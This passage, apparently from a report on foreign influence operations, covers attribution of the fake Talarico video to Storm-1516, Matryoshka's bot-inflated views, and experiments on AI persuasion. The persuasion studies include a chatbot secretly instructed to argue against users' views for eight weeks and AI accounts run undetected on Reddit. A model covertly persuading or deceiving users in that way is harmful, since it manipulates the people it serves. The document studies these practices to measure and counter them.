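| A known operation is responsible | Accounts, websites or files from its earlier campaigns |
| A government directs the operation | Payments, internal documents, intercepted messages, confessions |

Researchers without access to private records can often support the first three claims but seldom the fourth. Many use "Russia-aligned" for an operation that serves Russian interests when they can't show that the government runs it. Sometimes they can't go even that far. Alethea's *PromptPasta* describes accounts created in batches, with reused profile pictures and identical replies. It reports strong signs of coordination but leaves the attribution uncertain.

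### What "high confidence" means

Attributions are often hedged with both a probability and a confidence level. Words such as "likely" express the probability. Under the US intelligence agencies' standard, "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The confidence level describes the evidence behind the judgement. High confidence means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means credible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means scanty or doubtful information. High confidence doesn't imply a high probability, since someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

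In January 2017, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 election. The National Security Agency agreed, but with only moderate confidence. Private companies have adopted these terms, but one company's "high confidence" may not meet the same standard as another's.

Some attributions only partly identify the actor. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, judged that an operation aimed at Iran was "most likely" the work of an Israeli government body or a private subcontractor working closely with one. An important clue was that accounts in the network posted an AI-generated video of a strike on Evin prison in Tehran while Israel was still attacking it. That timing is hard to explain without advance knowledge, but a contractor could have had that knowledge too.

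### The false accusation against Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account in the name of one of Talarico's former pupils posted two scripted videos in which a man said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012. Talarico did teach at the school the man named, from 2011 to 2013, so whoever wrote the script had done some research.

In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), the real former pupil told a fact-checker by phone that he wasn't the man in the video and that Talarico, the nominee, had never abused him. He thought someone had taken material from his Facebook account.

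The impersonating account dated from September, and X listed Romania as the country where its owner had signed up. The fact-checking site PolitiFact, whose article Ravitch (2026) reposted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*, described the account as "based in Romania". That goes too far, since a cheap service that routes traffic through another country can make a user seem to be there. The date is more useful because it suggests that someone prepared the account about a month before the accusation, although it doesn't show who.

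About 15 marketing bots (automated accounts used for promotion) then shared the accusation. Larger political accounts shared it next, including one with more than 185,000 followers, according to *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026). The bots made the post look popular, and the larger accounts could bring it to people who already trusted them. The owners of the larger accounts may not have known where the story came from.

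Forensic opinion supported the former pupil's denial. Lead Stories ran the videos through an automated detector, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated, and noticed that the lips didn't fully match the sound. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, reports that Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, also thought AI had probably generated the video. Farid added that it was consistent with earlier disinformation campaigns released near an election. That remark concerned timing and precedent, whereas image analysis can reveal how someone made a video but rarely identifies who paid for it.

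#### The links to Storm-1516

On 21 October, Graphika attributed the videos with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, and separately judged that they were "very likely" deepfakes. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, also attributed them to Storm-1516.

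One link to Storm-1516 was the story, which resembled that of a video the group had circulated in October 2024. In that video, a man posing as a former student of Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, falsely accused Walz of abuse. Darren Linvill, who runs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, told WIRED at the time that there was "little doubt" about the source, partly because the account that first shared the video resembled those in earlier Storm-1516 campaigns. The method had changed somewhat by 2026. Linvill told PolitiFact that the group had used a paid actor from West Africa against Walz, whereas the new video copied a real person's appearance.

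The recycled story is weak evidence on its own, because any hoaxer could have copied it from news coverage of the Walz video. Linvill also found that the accounts that shared the new material had shared earlier fakes from Storm-1516, which is stronger evidence.

The first accounts to share a fake can strengthen the case that Storm-1516 made it, but how much depends on what kind of accounts they are. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that Storm-1516 and an American hoaxer are equally likely to be responsible. If the accounts spread 80% of Storm-1516's fakes but only 5% of similar American hoaxes, the odds that Storm-1516 is responsible rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if they are partisan accounts that repeat almost any attack on a Democrat, they might also spread 60% of the American hoaxes, and the probability would be only about 57%. These numbers are invented,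 but they illustrate why investigators care more about obscure first amplifiers than about famous later ones. Even obscure bots are imperfect evidence, since several customers can hire the same ones.

Agreement between research groups is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. Their analysts worked separately, but they were probably comparing the same public posts with much the same record of earlier campaigns, so they could have made the same mistake. The attribution to Storm-1516 is still convincing. An American imitator is possible but less likely, because they would have had to prepare the account in advance, copy the Walz story and attract the same amplifiers.

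X had suspended the account by 22 October. It said the users who first posted the videos had broken its rules, which it could enforce without knowing that Russians were involved. Attribution mattered more for finding related accounts and warning voters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, and that several AI chatbots had repeated the accusation.

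### What the lawmakers added

On the day Graphika published its attribution, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, spoke publicly about a classified report on Russian interference. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports their account separately from the researchers' findings. The lawmakers said Moscow was using AI to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and the elections. According to Sellers, Warner named Talarico and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia as targets.

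This may not be official confirmation that Russia made the October video, because Warner could have been referring to other material. In September, Graphika had already found Russia-aligned videos attacking both men, which came from a different operation. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report of 18 September that, according to classified assessments, the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign. Those assessments came before the accusation against Talarico and make Russian involvement more plausible in general, but the public case that Storm-1516 made this particular video rests on the researchers' work.

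Secret evidence, such as an intercepted message, may be the only way to prove that a government gave an order, but publishing it might reveal how an intelligence agency got it. If it stays secret, outsiders can't check it for mistakes and have to trust whoever describes it. Warner and Himes belong to the party that the videos attacked, which gives sceptical voters a reason to want another source. That doesn't make their account false, and they also thought Russia might target Republicans who support Ukraine.

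In 2024, US agencies publicly attributed a fake video to Russia. It showed someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump, and was one of several election fakes that PolitiFact checked that autumn. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had helped to identify Russian fakes in earlier elections, didn't respond when the Associated Press asked about the 2026 videos. An agency could at least publish its judgement, its confidence level and the general kind of evidence it used without exposing a source.

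### How Storm-1516 and Matryoshka differ

Storm-1516 gets its name from Microsoft's system for labelling threats. The operation has been active since at least late 2023, and Alethea's *Storm-1516* lists its usual methods as forged whistleblower videos, staged actors and fake news websites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, published the longest public record of the operation in May 2025, a technical study of 77 campaigns since August 2023. In a typical campaign, a disposable or paid account posts testimony from a supposed insider. Websites posing as news outlets repeat it, which gives later posts an article to cite, and pro-Russian influencers share it with their followers.

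Storm-1516 has targeted Kamala Harris, the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar and Germany's Greens, among others, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) records that in summer 2026 the operation used deepfakes and manipulated voices against the French presidential hopeful Raphaël Glucksmann, his partner and a journalist. Researchers have linked Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence, so they are willing to call it more than "aligned" with Moscow. That link comes from earlier research on the operation as a whole, and the Talarico video adds little evidence for it.

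Matryoshka, the operation behind the September videos about Talarico, uses two groups of accounts, a technique VIGINUM described in 2024. One group posts the fakes, and the other quotes those posts in replies to journalists and fact-checkers, often asking them to check the story. Anyone who investigates every request loses time and may publicise the fake. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, named the operation after the Russian nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another. Other researchers call it Operation Overload because it floods newsrooms with fakes.

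| | Storm-1516 | Matryoshka (Operation Overload) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical fake | One detailed accusation, often from an invented or impersonated witness | Many short clips carrying the logos of real news outlets |
| First accounts | A disposable account, sometimes posing as the witness | Batches of fake or repurposed accounts |
| Route to the public | Bots, fake news sites and influencers | Mass posting and messages to journalists |
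| Useful clues | Recycled stories and familiar amplifiers | Repeated formats, hashtags and posting patterns |

In September 2026, Antibot4Navalny gave the news site The Insider 16 videos with the CNN logo in which celebrities seemed to call Democrats criminals and ask people not to vote for them. On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts on X with the same hashtags each carried two such videos, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The posts later had high view counts, inflated by fake engagement.

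Some of the celebrity videos may not be deepfakes. Graphika found that the accounts had added text to authentic footage of stars such as Julia Roberts, claiming the stars supported the campaign. Meduza, drawing on the same tracking project as The Insider, describes AI-generated deepfakes of Roberts, Robert De Niro and Cher. The operation could easily have used both methods. A detector that looked only for AI would miss genuine footage with a false caption, but an investigator could still connect the clips through the accounts and hashtags.

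Graphika attributed the September material with high confidence to Operation Overload and to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeniy Prigozhin founded, based on the features of the posts and videos and how they spread. The foundation had published a supposed investigation accusing the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, of sabotaging opposition parties before the Berlin election, and a pro-Kremlin journalist then republished it. Some clips falsely cited VIGINUM and the BBC to argue that Democrats were inventing Russian interference. An impostor could imitate the style of such material, but copying several accounts' habits across two countries would take some effort.

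### A Chinese operation that only X could see

In August 2026, X announced that it had removed an operation of 200,000 fake accounts, which it attributed to China. Berrien reports in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that one group of the accounts promoted claims about AI data centres in American debates over energy. An outside researcher could hardly have mapped a network of that size, but X can see which addresses and devices people use to log in, so it can connect accounts that never post the same link or phrase.

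Those private records are often the best evidence of coordination, but the public has to trust the company's reading of them. Elon Musk, who controls X, also controls xAI, which runs large data centres, so his businesses benefit if opposition to data centres looks Chinese. The attribution may well be right, but X could make it more credible by letting independent researchers examine a sample of the accounts, with ordinary users' personal details removed.

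### Mistaking domestic speech for foreign activity

Copied text can mislead many observers into assuming that a bot network is at work. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis of posts about the false hospital story. It found 605 copied or nearly identical posts, but no independent proof of coordination. People also copy posts they like, and some do it to attract followers.

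A larger mistake followed Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October 2026. Popular posts claimed that accounts supporting Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD had suddenly gone quiet, and that this proved Russians ran them. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim about Trump and the AfD.

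In Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, its founder John Kelly tested the claim that AfD communities contained a mass of Russian-run accounts. The most cited chart measured automated traffic from Yandex's network, mainly from the program that indexes web pages for its search engine, and contained no data on social media accounts. On Sunday 11 October, accounts in AfD communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Kelly's test shows that the supposed evidence for a mass of Russian-run accounts didn't exist, but it doesn't prove that these communities contain none, since such accounts needn't depend on Yandex.

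Commercial operators cause similar confusion. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* (2026) describes a business that hired actors and used AI-written material to profit from America's political divisions. Its methods resemble Storm-1516's, so an investigator who relied on the format of the videos could easily blame the wrong country.

Americans' posts can be part of a foreign operation, so it is also an error to assume that they are all domestic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Russia recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and channelled money to prominent right-leaning influencers in 2024. In such cases, an accurate attribution has to specify who paid whom and what each of them knew. Calling everyone involved a Russian agent would be false and would give politicians an easy way to dismiss sincere critics.

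### Less data and fewer copied phrases

Researchers have also lost much of the data that made these investigations possible. X ended free access to its API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Large companies with commercial data can still test a claim like the one about Yandex, but a university team or local newspaper now often can't. Suspending an account also removes data, though on a smaller scale. When X closed the account that impersonated Talarico's former pupil, its posts disappeared from public view, but Lead Stories had already archived them.

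AI-written text removes another source of evidence. A common way to find copying is to count shared words. For the sets of words *A* and *B* in two posts, the Jaccard score is

*J* = (number of words in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (number of different words in *A* and *B* together)

"The mayor took bribes" and "the mayor took money" use five different words between them and share three, so they score 0.6. "City hall's boss was on the take" makes nearly the same accusation as the first sentence but shares only "the" with it, so that pair scores 0.1. A language model can produce thousands of such variations, and an investigator looking for repeated phrases would miss them.

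Cho and Yoon (2026) tried to measure this change in *Amplification to Synthesis*. They took posts made during one presidential debate in 2016 and another in 2024, grouped them by meaning, and compared the wording within each group. The average similarity score fell from 0.99 to 0.27, which they consider consistent with generative AI use.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. The 1,063 posts from 2016 came from accounts already attributed to Russia, and about 40% were retweets, which repeat the original text exactly. The 132,923 posts from 2024 were general tweets about the election, and only 0.01% were retweets. Ordinary users retweet often, so whoever assembled the 2024 data probably left retweets out. One group from 2024 consisted of 1,372 posts about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris. Posts by human fans about the endorsement would also have differed in wording from one another.

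As the same example shows, searching for similar meanings instead of similar words catches paraphrases, but it also catches everyone talking about the same news. Behaviour is a better guide here. *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), from Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, described a network that used AI to write political replies on X. The accounts only replied to other people's posts and never answered when someone replied to them. They averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. None of those signs depends on repeated wording, although an operator who read the study could program the next accounts to answer back.

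## Measuring whether an influence operation reaches and persuades people

Some of the fake celebrity videos that Matryoshka posted on X before the 2026 midterms gained as many as 200,000 views in their first hour, after which the counts stopped moving. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Meduza summarises. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's explanation that the operators were using "an army of bots to inflate view counts".

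X counts a view whenever a post appears on screen for a logged-in account, whether or not a person is looking. Views from real people usually tail off over hours or days, but automated views stop abruptly when the bots finish. A sudden stop is therefore better evidence of fake views than a lack of likes, because many people watch a clip without liking it.

Operators can fake likes as well. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found a video about supposed US election fraud, in the same style as Matryoshka's videos, that had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. None of the videos in that batch had reached 7,000 views. The Odessa Journal reports an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study in which some of Matryoshka's TikTok videos had ten times more likes than views, which is hard to explain unless somebody bought the likes. On Bluesky, where the operation seems to have bought less engagement, its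 posts averaged fewer than one like each.

Fake engagement is cheap to buy, and NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, regularly tests platforms by buying it. In one recent round, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, views and similar actions across seven platforms. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, their best result so far.

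High engagement numbers may help a post look popular, but they may also be meant to impress whoever funds the operation. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, studied leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), he argues that the company exaggerated its success to the Kremlin and presented Western news coverage of its fakes as proof that they worked.

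### Output, views, reach and effect

Unlike an intimate deepfake, a campaign to change public opinion fails unless it reaches people and persuades some of them. Four quantities are easy to confuse when measuring this.

| | What it counts | How to measure it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Posts, videos or articles that an operation publishes | Count them | Nobody may see them |
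| Recorded views | Times a platform logs a post as displayed | Read the public counter | Includes bots and repeat views |
| Reach | Real people who saw the material | Use platform records, or volunteers who share their feeds | People scroll past much of their feed |
| Effect | Changes in belief or behaviour that the material caused | Compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't | Rarely possible outside an experiment |

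The public can usually see only an influence operation's output and its recorded views, not its reach or effect. Matryoshka produced at least 16 celebrity videos and recorded hundreds of thousands of views. Its reach was probably tiny compared with those views, and no one has measured its effect.

### The breakout scale

Investigators often need to judge quickly how serious an operation is, long before anyone could survey its audience. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at Graphika, proposed ranking operations by how far their material travels.

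| Category | How far the material has travelled |
| --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

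On the public evidence, Matryoshka's celebrity videos belong in Category One, or in Category Two if the operators also posted them on other platforms. Even Category One may overstate their reach, because the scale has no category for posts that mostly reach bots. The accusation against James Talarico spread further. Political accounts with large followings shared it, and one post passed 1.3 million views, so it reached at least Category Two.

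One example of a breakout is a fake video from February 2025 that carried the logo of the cable channel E! News and claimed that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid millions of dollars for film stars to visit Ukraine. City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes how an anonymous account with more than 700,000 followers posted it on 5 February and Elon Musk then reposted it to his 220 million. The video drew more than 4 million views and stayed online after both E! News and the actor Ben Stiller had called it bogus.

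Musk's repost puts the video in Category Five, but the video can't have caused the decision to dismantle USAID. Two days before it appeared, Musk, who was running the government's cost-cutting drive, had boasted about shutting the agency down. The video may have hardened support for a decision that he and others had already made. A high category therefore shows that many people probably saw a fake, but it doesn't show that the fake changed what happened.

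The top half of the scale also depends on how other people react. Journalists wrote about Matryoshka's videos to expose them, which isn't the amplification that Category Four describes. But Matryoshka sends its fakes to newsrooms in the hope of coverage, and new readers can learn from a headline about fake celebrity videos what the celebrities supposedly said. If a government announced new measures in response, the operation could arguably move straight to Category Six even if it hadn't convinced any voters.

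Some operations don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that try to go viral but underrates those that build relationships. It cites an operation that the AI company Anthropic found in 2025, in which a commercial service used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake personas for political clients. An account that spent a year befriending ten local journalists would stay in Category One, even though it might affect what a whole city reads.

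There is no agreed way to measure an influence operation's impact. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several methods and finds that they use different words, such as "effect" and "effectiveness", for overlapping ideas. Two reports that describe an operation's "impact" may be measuring different things.

### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016

The most detailed study of an influence operation's real reach is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines.

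In the last month before the election, an average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median was zero Russian posts, so the average overstates what most people saw. One per cent of respondents, only 15 people in this sample, received 70% of all the Russian posts that appeared in timelines, and 10% received 98%. The study's totals imply that those 15 people averaged roughly 30,000 Russian posts each over about eight months.

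The people most exposed also needed little persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Few people followed the Russian accounts, and by election day 75–80% of the exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts.

The researchers compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. In their best estimate, exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

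Even the top of that interval would probably not have changed the election result through Twitter alone. The estimate applies to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, about 0.16% of all voters would have switched. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin in a typical state would have moved by about a third of a point. To win, Clinton would have needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Trump's margin was 0.77 points.

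The study can't prove that the posts had no effect, because the researchers observed who saw them rather than assigning people at random to see them. They counted a post as exposure if it appeared in someone's timeline, even if the person never read it. The study's biggest omission is the other Russian operation of 2016, the theft and release of Democratic emails. A person who read newspaper coverage of those emails every day could still count as unexposed.

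### A propaganda site that switched to AI

AI lets an operation publish more, and researchers could measure how much more using DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite them. Investigators know this because the site's operators forgot to delete some of the model's notes, including one that described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

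Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

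The researchers then tested whether the quality of the articles had suffered. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and had 880 American adults read them and rate how far they agreed with the main claim. In both sets, people who had read an article agreed with its claim more than people who hadn't. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

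That result is useful for understanding cost, but it provides little evidence about influence. The researchers counted articles rather than readers, and they chose what the participants read. Most of the AI articles were probably filler, meant to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper so that the occasional invented story would seem plausible. The site's biggest success was a false claim that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it. AI multiplied the filler, but it is unknown whether it also produced more stories like the one about the yachts.

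### Persuasion in experiments

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds when they pay attention to it. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

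A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points when it was told to focus on facts and evidence. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

Two of the findings matter most for propaganda. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. An operation also doesn't need a leading company's best model. The researchers generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their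 claims less accurate, which is a smaller drawback for a propagandist than for a public health agency.

AI has since become more persuasive than ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found it more persuasive than the experts.

Changing someone's opinion is different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which involved 14,779 people, found that conversations with AI also led participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. Researchers who measure only opinions could therefore miss a campaign that gets people to act, or warn about one that doesn't.

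### Why the results may not carry over to a feed

In the British experiment, people spent an average of nine minutes talking with a model. Someone scrolling through X may give a stranger's post a second or two, among others that contradict it. Experiments also skip the hardest part of a propagandist's job, which is getting people to look. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that distributing material often costs more than producing it, so cheaper text doesn't remove the main expense.

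There are also reasons to expect the opposite. People may come to trust an assistant they use every day, and repeated nudges over months might persuade them more than a single conversation would. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

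For eight weeks, three groups used the same chatbot. In one group, it had secret instructions to argue against users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. In the other two, it had no such instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

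| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion, measured in standard deviations, which show how widely people's answers vary.

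The main obstacle was that people seldom talked about anything that led to the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but the share still reached only 60%.

But low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it averaged 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, among them. That is still only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. The chatbot's remarks were brief, and when it argued against basic income it often acknowledged the benefits first. The open conversation's effect also looks larger because Velez and colleagues measured it immediately. If it faded as quickly as the effect in the British experiment, it would fall to around 0.14 within a month, about four times the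 hidden effect.

A foreign government is usually in a weaker position than the people who ran this experiment, who controlled an assistant that participants were paid to use at least ten times a week. Matryoshka's operators have to get strangers to stop scrolling. But a campaign might reach people indirectly through chatbots, as it did when several chatbots repeated the accusation against Talarico. Users who ask about a candidate have already chosen the subject, so the obstacle that held back the hidden persuasion wouldn't apply.

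Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human-written material. AI companies that investigated operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the output widely. Only about 1% of social media posts flagged as misleading were also identified as AI-generated. That figure excludes fakes nobody noticed and predates the 2026 midterms, but it suggests far less AI-generated material than many people predicted.

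### Whether the threat is exaggerated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that people who want false stories already have more than they can read, so a larger supply changes little. Better-made fakes add little because simple ones already serve their purpose, and personalised messages persuade only slightly better than general ones.

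Later evidence supports much of this. Tailoring added less than half a point in the British experiment, and DC Weekly's AI articles were no more persuasive than the ones it had copied. The argument about quality looks weaker now that AI can beat champion debaters, but that advantage comes from long conversations, which most propaganda doesn't involve.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that political misinformation depends far more on people's demand for it than on AI.

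The study is good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but it is now dated. A few hundred dollars is a trivial expense for one video, but at that price ten thousand videos would cost millions. The database also included only cases that journalists had found, so it would miss any successful deception that nobody exposed.

#### Effects too small to measure

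Critics of the reassuring view often point to close elections, where a tiny effect could decide who wins. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. No survey could detect an effect that small. A simple comparison would need about four million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in a candidate's support between people who saw a fake and people who didn't. The interval in the experiment by Velez and colleagues does not rule out a shift of 3.7 points.

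This is a good reason not to treat "no effect found" as "no effect". It's a weaker reason to single out foreign propaganda, since rain on polling day or one more local advert could also decide an election that close. Anyone who claims that a particular campaign decided an election still needs evidence.

#### Accounts that nobody has identified

Eady and colleagues could measure exposure only to accounts that Twitter had already identified. An undetected operation would look like ordinary conversation in their data. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn about "AI swarms", groups of automated accounts that keep stable identities, write in different voices and adapt to how people respond. They built a simulated social network with up to 100,000 AI agents to study such campaigns. The simulation can help researchers test their methods, but its agents change their views according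 to rules the researchers chose, so it isn't evidence that real people would change theirs.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had secretly run AI accounts for months on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Their draft paper said the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as people's comments did. Moderators objected angrily, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper. The result can't be applied to a normal feed because users of that forum ask for counterarguments, but the experiment shows that automated accounts can take part in a discussion for months without being caught.

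#### Slow damage to trust

Some campaigns may aim to discourage people rather than convert them. Re: Russia's *Mistrust Makers* describes research on pro-Kremlin bots in Russian social networks, which were most active where users already supported the government. The bots won few new supporters, but they made opponents think they were more outnumbered than they really were. A study that looks for people changing sides, or for changes within a few weeks, would miss this. Trust in elections or the press could fall over many years for many reasons, and there is no unexposed public to compare with.

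Exaggerating foreign influence can do similar damage. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Zelensky was among those who repeated a false story that drone strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian bots. People said social media suddenly felt friendlier, but Graphika found that the clearest falls in activity were in Russian-speaking communities, not the Western ones in the story. A voter who believes that most of her opponents are Russian bots has lost some trust in democracy, even if no bot has persuaded her of anything. Heer (2026) argues in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* that blaming foreigners for hostility online excuses platforms and their own users too easily.

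There is fairly strong evidence that the campaigns studied so far did not persuade people on a mass scale. It is plausible that influence operations slowly damage trust, but this is mostly untested, so we shouldn't assume that the damage is either large or absent.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes could damage trust by giving politicians a new excuse to dismiss real evidence, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photo of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was made with AI. Other photos and videos from the event also showed the crowd. Whether the claim helped him is unknown, and one case couldn't show whether the liar's dividend exists.

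In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing scandals as misinformation, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real politician's scandal. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

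Both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician among their own party, the other party and independents when the scandal was presented as text. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They were largely ineffective when the scandal was presented as video. The false denials didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

These results only partly support Chesney and Citron's theory, which was about genuine recordings. In the experiments, the excuse worked for written reports, which politicians were denying long before deepfakes existed, but mostly failed for recordings, which deepfakes were supposed to undermine.

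People may no longer resist denials of video evidence as strongly as they did in the experiments, which researchers ran before anyone could produce a convincing video from a written description. People resist these denials partly because they think video is hard to fake, and each realistic AI clip they see gives them less reason to think so. Repeating the video experiments now would show whether this resistance has weakened. If it has, a state could benefit from making many obvious fakes that persuade nobody, because they would make its allies' denials of real recordings more believable.

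### What can be known about the 2026 midterms

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how Russian campaigns affected voters in the 2026 midterms. The classified report that Mark Warner and Jim Himes discussed in October found no proven attempts to hack election systems or campaign networks, according to Meduza. That is reassuring about vote counting, but it doesn't show whether the fake videos influenced anyone.

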